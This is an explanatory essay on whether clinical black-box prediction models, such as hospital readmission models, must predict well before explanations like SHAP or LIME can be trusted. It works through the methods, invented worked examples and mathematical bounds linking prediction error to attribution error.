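# Must a black-box clinical model predict well before its explanations can be trusted?

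## What it means to trust an explanation of a clinical model

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will have some later event, such as a stroke or an unplanned return to hospital. Many older models are short formulas or point scores that a doctor can check by hand. Many newer ones are black-box models, which means a person cannot follow how they get from inputs to output by inspecting them. Usually this is because the model has too many parts to read, as with a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. A model can also be a black box because its details are secret. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* (2020) describes a hospital whose staff see a readmission score from 0 to 100, coloured red, yellow or green, beside each patient's name. The score comes from Epic, the vendor of the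 hospital's records software. It is calculated with a fairly ordinary regression formula, but the hospital may not publish the variables or their weights, so an outside reader cannot check it.

Developers try to make up for this with post hoc explanations, which are descriptions of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate method. A common form is the attribution, a number for how much one input contributed to a prediction.

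Readmission to hospital within 30 days is a useful test case because hospitals want to predict it but mostly cannot predict it very well. Mortensen, Atuegwu and Sacco (2026), in *Leveraging nonlinear relationships and interactions to improve 30-day pneumonia readmission machine learning*, trained three models on the records of 2,752 pneumonia patients at one Connecticut hospital, 9.9% of whom came back within 30 days. Given one patient who returned and one who did not, the models gave the higher risk to the one who returned 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper nonetheless charts the ten most influential inputs for each model, and the charts differ. The top inputs are haemoglobin and haematocrit (two measures of red blood cells) in the first model, a diagnosis of drug abuse in the second, and blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) in the third. Only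 30 patients had the drug abuse diagnosis. It ranked so high partly because the researchers averaged each diagnosis's influence over only the patients who had it. When they averaged over everyone, almost all the diagnoses dropped off the charts.

That level of accuracy is typical. Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, reached 66% to 69% on the same measure with 101,766 hospital stays of patients with diabetes, and called their framework "clinically interpretable" after adding attributions. Havranek, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records*, cite 64% to 68% for the US government's models and 68% to 69% for a German study of more than four million stays. Higher accuracy is possible, since their own model, built on unusually detailed records from eight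 Swiss hospitals, reached 78%.

Suppose a hospital runs such a model, and its average predicted risk is 20%. (The model and its figures are invented.) A doctor opens a patient's record and sees a predicted risk of 38%. On a chart beside it, prior admissions add 12 percentage points and low haemoglobin adds 6. The doctor knows that the model predicts only modestly well. Can the doctor trust the chart?

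Whether a clinical model must predict well before its explanations can be trusted depends on what trusting an explanation means. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. Trusting an explanation is different from both. A doctor can accept the chart as a correct account of how the model reached its prediction of 38% and still refuse to act on that prediction.

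### How the explanation methods work

The doctor's chart is of the kind that SHAP produces. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The attribution of input *i* is

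$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* becomes known as well. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. So the formula amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how far each moves the prediction, and averaging over every order in which one could reveal them.

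The two inputs can be revealed in two orders. In the invented model, the prediction is 20% with neither known, 30% with only prior admissions known, 24% with only haemoglobin known, and 38% with both known.

| Order of revealing | Prior admissions add | Haemoglobin adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions first | 30 − 20 = 10 points | 38 − 30 = 8 points |
| Haemoglobin first | 38 − 24 = 14 points | 24 − 20 = 4 points |
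| Average (the attribution) | 12 points | 6 points |

The attributions sum to 18 points, the full difference between 38% and 20%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have both this property and two others: an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Prior admissions add 10 points alone but 14 on top of haemoglobin, so together they raise the model's prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. The averaging hides this interaction because it splits the extra 4 points evenly between the two inputs, and nobody could recover them from the finished chart.

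Real models have more inputs. Twenty inputs give over a million sets *S*, so software usually estimates the Shapley values or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. The software also has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown. It can draw them from patients who resemble this one on the known inputs (conditional Shapley values) or fill them in without regard to the known inputs (interventional Shapley values). The two methods can give different attributions.

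Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which explains a black-box model's prediction for a single patient. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The formula only has to match the model for records similar to this patient's. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even for those records, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

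Permutation importance describes a whole model rather than a single prediction. An analyst shuffles one input, such as haemoglobin, among the patients and measures how much the model's error rises. The idea comes from Leo Breiman's work on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the input, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error.

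Permutation importance uses the patients' actual outcomes and SHAP does not, so the two methods can give opposite results. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated 20 inputs of pure noise and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then trained a model on a small sample. The model learned chance patterns in that sample. SHAP showed that the model was using the inputs, while permutation importance on fresh data rated every input irrelevant. Both results were correct, because the model did use the inputs but none of them helped to predict the outcome.

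For images, the usual tool is a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the gradient of the model's score for a class with respect to each pixel. If the class is "pneumonia", for instance, a large gradient marks a pixel where a small change would move the pneumonia score a lot. These maps tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. The textbook also describes Grad-CAM, a popular alternative that uses one of the network's later layers, where each channel responds to some larger visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted channels and keeps only the positive part. This produces a coarse heatmap that can be stretched over the original X-ray.

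### How to say how well a model predicts

"Predicts only modestly well" needs the same care as "explains". The table gives the terms, with invented figures for the readmission model.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | The chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it | With an AUC of 0.65, the readmitted patient has the higher prediction in 65 of 100 such pairs |
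| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the outcome | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 return |
| Brier score | The mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (0 or 1); lower is better | A prediction of 38% adds 0.62² ≈ 0.38 to the sum if the patient returns, and 0.38² ≈ 0.14 if not |
| True risk | The actual probability of the outcome given the recorded inputs; no model using those inputs can predict better | Among countless patients with this same record, 20% return |
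| Irreducible error | The error that remains even when the true risk is predicted exactly | True risk 20%, prediction 20%: expected squared error 0.16 |
| Excess error | A model's error minus the irreducible error | True risk 20%, prediction 30%: 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01 |

The percentages quoted for the readmission studies are values of the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would make the predictions absurdly low but leave the AUC unchanged. They add that no AUC value shows that a model is useful, because the measure ignores the consequences of mistakes.

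The three Connecticut pneumonia models show that a model can rank patients somewhat better than chance and still be poorly calibrated. All three overstated the risk across the whole range. The two machine learning models had Brier scores of 0.12, where lower is better. Predicting the cohort's readmission rate of 9.85% for every patient would have scored about 0.09.

The split between irreducible and excess error follows from a little algebra, which Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, sets out. Let *q* be a patient's true risk and *p* the prediction. With probability *q* the patient returns and the squared error is (1 − *p*)²; otherwise it is *p*². The expected error is therefore

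$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is irreducible and the second is the excess. For a true risk of 20%, the irreducible part is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A prediction that misses by 10 points adds only 0.01, whatever the true risk. This makes it hard to judge a model by its Brier score, because a 10-point error on a 20% risk can be a large clinical mistake but barely changes the score.

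Analysts can observe whether a patient came back, but not the patient's true risk. They can check calibration by comparing average predictions with average outcomes in groups of patients, but they cannot directly measure how much of a real model's error is excess. A poor score may come from a bad model or from a nearly perfect model of an outcome that the recorded inputs hardly determine. Hoessly notes that when most true risks lie close to the average, even perfect predictions score about as badly as giving everyone the average. Readmission could well be partly such an outcome, since it depends on things like help at home that hospital records often lack.

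### What an explanation can be true to

The 12 points for prior admissions on the doctor's chart can be read as a statement about the software, that the model raised its prediction by that much because of the patient's earlier stays. They can also be read as a statement about people, that patients with earlier stays are more likely to come back. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named these two readings in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* An explanation is true to the model, or faithful, if it correctly describes what the model does, and true to the data if it correctly describes how the inputs relate to the outcome in patients.

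Chen and colleagues argue that whether an explanation should describe the model or the world depends on its use. Someone refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, even if it is a poor one, because that model made the decision. A biologist who trains a model to find the genes behind a tumour's response to a drug cares about the tumour, and would readily use a different model. Hospitals have both kinds of user. An engineer looking for a fault in the readmission model is like the loan applicant, while a manager who reads the chart to decide what a discharge programme should target is closer to the biologist.

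A doctor reading an explanation could want to learn about the model or about the disease, and much of the confusion starts there. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who reads SHAP values for a heart disease model to decide whether to trust its output. They specify that this doctor is not trying to learn how age or blood pressure relates to heart disease, and they say that people commonly misinterpret interventional SHAP values as evidence of such relationships. Molnar and colleagues make the same complaint more generally, that most explanation methods describe the model, but analysts often want to understand the process that produced the data.

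Even an explanation that is true to the data is not a causal claim. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, that attributions from a purely predictive model describe associations the model has learned. The 6 points for low haemoglobin do not mean that a transfusion would lower the patient's risk by 6 points, because low haemoglobin may simply be common in people who are ill for other reasons.

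Whether a black-box model must predict well before its explanations can be trusted depends on whether the reader needs them to be true to the model or to the data. A chart can describe a model perfectly even if the model predicts badly. The argument that a correct description of a bad model may reveal little about patients is about truth to the data.

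## Deciding whether an explanation must describe the model or the patients

The case against relying on explanations of a poor model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation method such as SHAP describes a trained model.
2. A model that predicts poorly does not resemble the process that produces outcomes in patients.
3. So a correct description of that model does not describe the process in patients.

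The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a poor model may still be right in places. A readmission model that used only prior admissions would predict badly, yet it could be right that patients with more earlier stays come back more often. However, the chart explaining a poor model's predictions doesn't show where the model is right, so it gives a doctor little reason to believe any particular claim about patients. With that correction, the argument is sound for claims about patients, and it doesn't apply to claims about the model.

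### How the argument developed

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made an early version of the argument in defence of black-box models. He aimed it at statisticians who fitted simple formulas, such as linear regressions, and read the coefficients as facts about the world. Conclusions from a fitted model, he wrote, are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and they may be wrong if the model emulates nature badly. He judged emulation by predictive accuracy, meaning how close the model's output is to nature's for the same case.

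One of the paper's examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient.

| Method | Patients misclassified | Variables ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Call every patient a survivor | 20.6% | none |
| Logistic regression on all 19 variables | 17.4% | 7 and 11 |
| Logistic regression on variables 7 and 11 only | 22.9% | |
| Random forest on all 19 variables | 12.3% | 12 and 17 |
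| Random forest on variable 12 only, or on 17 only | 14.3% | |

The full regression did little better than calling everyone a survivor, and its two top-ranked variables on their own did worse. The random forest identified two different variables, and either one alone predicted almost as well as all 19 together. The regression's own error rate fell to 15.7% when Breiman used only variable 12, one of those two. An analyst who trusted the regression's ranking would have overlooked that variable, although the full regression's poor accuracy was a reason to doubt the ranking.

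This is a small data set to base a general rule on. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients. Brad Efron, a statistician who had worked on the same records, pointed out in a reply printed with Breiman's paper that variable 12 or 17 had come up as important in 60% of resampled versions of the data, and variable 19 in 59%. Efron asked in what sense any of the three was "important".

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two ways an explanation can go wrong. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. Premise 1 is therefore an idealisation, since the description of a complicated model may be inaccurate. Murdoch and colleagues think that information from a poor model is unlikely to be accurate, but they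 do not dismiss it altogether. When predictive accuracy is not very high, they want an outside check, such as a further experiment. They also consider good average accuracy insufficient, because a model may do much worse on one class of cases. Nor would they trust interpretations of a model that changes dramatically after retraining on slightly less data.

Molnar and colleagues argue that "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model". They simulated an outcome from a known formula, $X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus random noise, and fitted three models to it. For each model they drew partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies, and compared them with the true curves. A linear regression had high error on both training and test data, and its plots were straight even where the true relationship was curved. A random forest had low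 error on its training data but much higher error on test data, and its curves were jagged, especially at the ends. A support vector machine had low error on both, and its curves were closest to the true ones. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) shows that the expected squared gap between a model's curve and the true curve splits into a systematic part (bias) and a part that varies from one training run to the next (variance). The straight lines mostly reflect bias, and the jagged curves mostly reflect variance.

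These examples concern associations. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, asked when a partial dependence plot can also show a cause. The plot's formula is identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived to estimate the effect of an intervention from observational data. An analyst can therefore interpret the model causally if it predicts well, so that it is "(hopefully) close to the law of nature", if enough is known about the causal structure to justify the formula, and if the plot is suitable.

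The condition about causal structure is demanding. The other inputs must account for every common cause of the input and the outcome, and none of them may be an effect of the input. A readmission model could easily break this rule, because low haemoglobin may lengthen a hospital stay and length of stay may well be another input. Zhao and Hastie regard the plots as a source of causal hypotheses, not a replacement for a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

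### What a good model has to resemble

A low AUC alone does not establish premise 2 for a particular model, since the recorded inputs may not allow a higher one. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) therefore compare a model with the optimal predictor, which has the smallest expected error possible with the given inputs. For readmission, if error is measured by the Brier score, the optimal predictor predicts each patient's true risk.

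They define model error as the difference between the explanation a method gives for the actual model and the one it would give for the optimal predictor. If the optimal predictor cannot help answer a question, no other model can either. If the optimal predictor can answer it, a model close to the optimum gives roughly the right answer, provided that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the explanation. How far prediction error limits attribution error is then a mathematical question.

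In the worked example, a neural network uses school records from Portugal to predict pupils' mathematics grades, and the aim is to estimate how those grades relate to grades in Portuguese, on a scale from 0 to 20. The estimate is quite precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range, where there are few pupils, the confidence band widens sharply, and most of the uncertainty comes from the model rather than the explanation method. A model can therefore support claims about ordinary cases but not about unusual ones. Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the confidence band assumes that the training procedure finds the optimal predictor on average, which nobody can test.

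### Why developers explain bad models

If hospitals explained only models that predict well, developers would lose one of their main ways to find out why a model predicts badly. The noise experiment by Molnar and colleagues is an extreme example. The inputs were pure noise, so the best possible model would have predicted the average for everyone. The model they trained with XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles of decision trees, was worthless as a source of knowledge about the world.

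The disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance was still useful to a developer. With only the SHAP values, the developer might have taken the inputs for real predictors, or with only the permutation results, concluded that the model ignored them. Together, the results indicate that the model has overfitted, because it relies on inputs that do not help it predict new cases. The developer can then try a simpler model or more data.

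Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two attitudes towards a model. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical norms, whereas a scientist trusts the model and wants to learn from it. They argue that scientists should not rely on a model until it has gone through several rounds of audit and improvement. The first useful explanations therefore come before the model is good. Murdoch and colleagues likewise write that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy in a fairness audit, and that developers can use explanations to choose better inputs and make the model more accurate.

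Suppose the invented readmission model, with its average risk of 20%, performs badly on recent patients. Suppose also that its charts show one ward code adding 9 points to many predictions, and a developer discovers that the hospital reassigned the code last year. The chart is not reliable evidence of how that ward's patients fare, but it helped the developer find the fault. An accurate model also needs this kind of inspection, because its accuracy may depend on a shortcut.

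Explanations are better at revealing what a bad model does wrong than what information it lacks. Attributions divide the prediction among the inputs that the explanation includes, so if the model predicts badly because nobody recorded whether patients have help at home, no attribution will show it.

### Conditional Shapley values do not repair a poor model

Chen and colleagues recommend conditional Shapley values, which respect the relationships among inputs in real patients, for explanations meant to be true to the data. Their experiments examine only how correlated inputs share credit, so they don't establish that switching to these values would make a hospital's charts true to the data.

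Their first demonstration used a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The model reached an AUC of 0.772 on test data. Interventional Shapley values gave BMI no credit, which correctly describes the model. Conditional values gave BMI some credit, and gave the other inputs less than the interventional values did, because BMI is correlated with inputs that the model uses.

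A simplified, invented version of the readmission model uses prior admissions and ignores the number of medications. Its average prediction is 20%, and its prediction for this patient is 32%. Patients with many prior admissions tend to take many medications, so the model's average prediction is 26% among patients who take the same number of medications as this patient.

| Method | Prior admissions | Number of medications | Total |
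|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 12 points | 0 points | 12 points |
| Conditional | 9 points | 3 points | 12 points |

Under the conditional method, learning the number of medications first raises the expected prediction from 20% to 26%. Learning it second adds nothing, because prior admissions already determine the prediction. Its average contribution is therefore 3 percentage points.

The better way to divide credit among inputs depends on the task. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they ranked inputs by interventional values than by conditional values. Conditional values had given credit to inputs that the model used little or not at all, so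 changing those inputs had little or no effect on its predictions.

Conditional values identified causal genes better than interventional values did in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 because a causal gene that the Lasso had dropped could still receive credit through a correlated gene that it had kept.

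Changing the model gave a similar benefit. The Elastic Net, a regression method that spreads weight across correlated inputs, recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso when both were explained with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas a key step in estimating the conditional values took six hours.

In the gene experiment, the simulated response was a sum and the Lasso fits sums, so the model had the right form. The experiment therefore does not show that conditional values can compensate for a model's wrong form or poor predictions, and there is reason to think they cannot. Suppose patients like the one in the table actually return 20% of the time, so the prediction of 32% is 12 points too high. Both methods must still account for the whole gap between the prediction and the average, so both divide those 12 mistaken points among the inputs, and the conditional method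 divides them among more inputs.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which places many explanation methods in one framework, supports this reading. Its exact results about how much information the inputs carry about the outcome require filling in the removed inputs conditionally on the remaining ones, and they assume the model is already optimal.

The choice of explanation method can matter a lot when the model is optimal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses an optimal classifier with two correlated inputs. One input, the suppressor, has no relation to the outcome on its own but helps the classifier correct the other. The ordinary partial dependence plot shows an effect for the suppressor whenever the two inputs are correlated, while a version that averages over the conditional distribution correctly shows none.

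### Matching the explanation to its use

Researchers often shift from explaining the model to explaining the data without saying so. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues conclude that high predictive accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for using explanations this way, and that explanations should be used to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

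The same slide occurs in medicine, which that review did not cover. *Machine learning identifies immune-perinatal predictors of infantile hemangioma*, a study of a common birthmark-like tumour in babies, introduces SHAP as a way to clarify how the model makes decisions. A few sentences later, it says the plots "identified dominant risk factors". *Interpretable machine learning identifies a clinically inferred inflammasome-associated inflammatory injury phenotype*, a study of children with adenovirus pneumonia, is more careful. It states that SHAP values show how much each input contributed to the model's prediction within the study's data set, and that nobody should take them as evidence that a variable drives severe disease.

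Guidance for clinical researchers tends to put performance first. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* advises choosing the best model, one with robust calibration and demonstrated clinical utility, and then interpreting its inputs with SHAP or LIME. This order is sensible for someone looking for risk factors, but it would be a poor rule for debugging a model.

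Advice to an individual patient needs the most from an explanation, because it usually concerns what would happen if something changed. David Cox, another statistician who replied to Breiman in 2001, objected that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how US cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A model can predict very well under present conditions and still be no guide to such a change. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, attributions are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even more rarely. *FADO* (2026) bypasses the predictive model and instead trains a neural network on simulated data sets with known causal effects, to estimate from a new data set how much changing each input would alter the outcome.

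*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes changing a model's prediction from changing the real state that the model predicts. If a model estimates the risk of Covid partly from coughing, cough drops may lower the predicted risk without making the person any less likely to have Covid. A loan applicant may get the loan they want by changing the bank's prediction, but a patient who lowers a predicted risk of readmission gains nothing unless the actual risk falls too.

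A patient who asks why the software flagged them is asking about the model, so a faithful explanation answers the question even if the flag was a mistake. The last row of the table covers advice about what to change.

| Use | Example for the readmission model | The explanation must be true to | Must the model predict well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Which inputs are behind the wrong predictions? | The model | No |
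| Audit | Does the model use ethnicity, directly or through correlated inputs? | The model | No |
| Finding risk factors | Do patients with low haemoglobin return more often? | The patients | Yes, but good prediction is not sufficient |
| Advising one patient | Would treating low haemoglobin lower this patient's risk? | The patients, including the effect of changing the input | Yes, if the advice rests on the model; it also needs causal evidence |

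## How prediction error limits feature attributions

No model predicts perfectly, so a SHAP chart meant to describe patients will contain some error. The correct attributions would be those SHAP produced if the model predicted every patient's true risk exactly. Two mathematical bounds limit how far prediction error can move the attributions from these correct values. One depends on the model's largest prediction error, which nobody can measure, and the other on its average squared error, which is closely tied to the Brier score.

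### The limit set by the largest error

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how much attributions can change when the model changes. Suppose the predictions of two models never differ by more than some amount ε. SHAP works with averages of predictions, the *v*(*S*) in the Shapley formula, and these averages cannot differ by more than ε either. Each step in the formula subtracts one average from another, so a step can differ by at most 2ε. An attribution is an average of steps, so it too can differ by at most 2ε. With *d* inputs, the total difference, taken as the square root of the summed squares, is at most √*d* times that:

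$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\;\max|f-f'|$$

Here φ(*f*, *x*) is the list of attributions for model *f* and patient *x*. The true risk can serve as the second model, which doesn't have to be software. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that bringing a model closer to the best possible classifier brings its attributions closer to the correct ones.

Suppose the readmission model has 20 inputs and its predictions are never more than 5 percentage points from the true risk (all figures for this model are invented). Each attribution is then within 10 points of the right value, and the total error is at most 2 × √20 × 5 ≈ 45 points. These limits give little assurance when the average risk is 20%, though Lin and colleagues call them conservative.

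The error in a single attribution can come close to its limit, though. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare diagnosis that is unrelated to the other inputs. The model overstates the risk by 5 points for these patients and understates it by 5 points for everyone else. Its average error is −4.9 points, so for a patient with the diagnosis, the chart overstates the diagnosis's contribution by 5 − (−4.9) = 9.9 points.

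The more serious problem is that performance measures give the average error on real patients, not the largest error on any possible input. A model could be exactly right for 99% of patients and 50 points too high for the other 1%. Its excess Brier score would be only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, but with 20 inputs the limit on total attribution error would be 447 points, which is too high to be useful.

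For interventional Shapley values, the largest error has to include errors on patients who could not exist, because these values combine some of this patient's inputs with inputs from anyone else. The two models therefore have to be close on all combinations of inputs, whereas conditional values only require them to be close on realistic records. No hospital has outcomes for impossible patients, and their true risk is undefined.

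### The limit set by the average error

For conditional Shapley values, the average squared prediction error is enough to bound the error in the attributions. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved that for any two models, the average squared difference between their attributions, summed over the inputs, never exceeds the average squared difference between their predictions. The following derivation replaces one of the models with the true risk, which connects the result to the Brier score, and adds a lower limit.

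Let *r* be a patient's true risk, *f* the model's prediction and *g* = *f* − *r* the error. Shapley values are linear, so φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*) − φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*) = φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*), where φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the attribution to input *i*. The error in that attribution is therefore the attribution SHAP would give if it explained the model's error instead of its prediction.

If we reveal a patient's inputs one at a time, in a fixed order, the expected error given the inputs so far starts at the average of *g* over all patients and ends at *g* for this patient. Each new input raises the expectation for some patients and lowers it for others. Among patients whose earlier inputs match, these changes average zero because the previous expectation was already that group's average of *g*. The changes from different inputs are therefore uncorrelated across all patients, and their variances add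 up to the variance of *g*.

That holds for every order. An attribution averages an input's steps over all orders, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. So the expected squared attribution errors sum to at most Var(*g*).

The lower limit uses the fact that attributions sum to the prediction minus its average. The attribution errors must therefore sum to *g* minus its average. When *d* numbers have a fixed sum, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are all equal, which gives at least Var(*g*)/*d* on average. Finally, Var(*g*) is the average of *g*² minus the square of the average error, and the average of *g*² is the excess Brier score. Putting these together:

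$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{d}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}E\bigl[(\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(r))^2\bigr]\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}(g)\;\le\;E[g^2]=\text{excess Brier score}$$

A small invented example lets readers check the arithmetic. The model has two yes/no inputs: many prior admissions and low haemoglobin. The inputs are unrelated, and each is "yes" for half the patients, so each row describes a quarter of them. All errors are in percentage points.

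| Patient | Error in the prediction | Error in the attribution to admissions | Error in the attribution to haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many admissions, low haemoglobin | +8 | +5 | +3 |
| Many admissions, normal haemoglobin | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Few admissions, low haemoglobin | −4 | −5 | +1 |
| Few admissions, normal haemoglobin | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Average square | 24 | 17 | 5 |

The two steps have variances of 16 and 8 if SHAP reveals admissions first, and 4 and 20 if it reveals haemoglobin first. Each pair sums to 24, the variance of the prediction error. The squared attribution errors sum to 17 + 5 = 22, which lies between the limits of 12 and 24.

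The prediction for patients in the second row is exactly right, but both attributions are wrong by 3 points. The errors cancel when the attributions are combined in the prediction, but they still appear on the chart.

The derivation assumes, as Lin and colleagues do, that the software computes conditional values exactly. In practice, the software must estimate which values the missing inputs take in similar patients, and Lin and colleagues describe the estimation procedures as complex and error-prone. Any estimation error is in addition to the error that the formula covers.

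### What a Brier score implies for a chart

Suppose patients' true risk of readmission averages 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Predicting 20% for every patient gives an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. Predicting each patient's true risk gives 0.160 − 0.1² = 0.150, the best possible score. A model can therefore improve on the constant prediction by at most 0.010.

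The table compares the two extremes with two models that fall between them. The last column gives the typical total attribution error, which is the square root of the average sum of squared attribution errors across inputs. These values assume 20 inputs and predictions that are right on average.

| Model | Brier score | Excess | Typical total attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
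| Better model | 0.152 | 0.002 | 1.0 to 4.5 points |
| Worse model | 0.158 | 0.008 | 2.0 to 8.9 points |
| 20% for everyone | 0.160 | 0.010 | 2.2 to 10 points |

A model that predicts 20% for everyone gives every input an attribution of zero. Its attribution error therefore equals the full size of the true attributions, so the last row measures how much there is to explain. The upper limit on the worse model's attribution error is 8.9 points, only slightly better than the 10 points for the model that predicts 20% for everyone. The better model's upper limit is less than half the worse model's. The two models' scores differ by 0.006, which a reader could easily dismiss as trivial.

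The attribution errors reach the top of each range when the inputs are independent and the prediction error is a sum of separate contributions from each input. If the 20 inputs also matter equally, each true attribution is typically about 2.2 points. Errors that spread evenly over the inputs could then be as large as 1.0 point per input for the better model and 2.0 points for the worse one, whose typical bar on the chart would be off by about its own length. The attribution errors reach the bottom of each range when every input has the same share of the prediction error, as when one test appears in the records under 20 names.

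The same reasoning gives a rule for rankings. Many studies chart the average size of each input's attributions and report the order. Prediction error can reverse two inputs only if the errors in their average sizes add up to at least the gap between them. The smallest excess Brier score that allows this is half the squared gap, when the two errors are equal in size. So if two bars on the chart differ by more than √(2 × excess), their order is the true one. This threshold is 6.3 points for the better model and 12.6 points for the worse model, and 12.6 points is wider than any gap that a chart of the true risk could show in this population. Neighbouring inputs in a typical "top ten" list often differ by a fraction of a point, so neither model's score guarantees their order.

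The two machine learning models for pneumonia patients in Connecticut had Brier scores about 0.03 worse than that of a constant prediction, so their excess was at least 0.03. The upper limit on their typical attribution error is therefore at least 17 percentage points, in a population where about 10% of patients return. The attributions may be more accurate than this limit suggests, because the models generally overstated risk, and a general overstatement can leave attributions unaffected.

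Everything above assumes that the excess Brier score is known. In practice, a hospital knows its model's score but not the best possible one, and estimating the difference is a separate problem.

### Errors that leave the order of the inputs intact

SHAP measures attributions relative to the average prediction. If a model adds 10 points to every patient's true risk, the average also rises by 10 points, and every attribution stays correct. In the derivation, Var(*g*) is a tighter limit than the excess Brier score because a uniform error adds to the score but not to the variance.

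Shrinking the predictions does more damage to the sizes of the attributions. Suppose a model halves every deviation from the average, so that a true risk of 30% becomes 25% and a true risk of 10% becomes 15%. Its excess Brier score is a quarter of 0.010, so it scores 0.1525. By linearity, it also halves every attribution. The inputs keep their order and signs, and the AUC does not change because the patients keep their order too.

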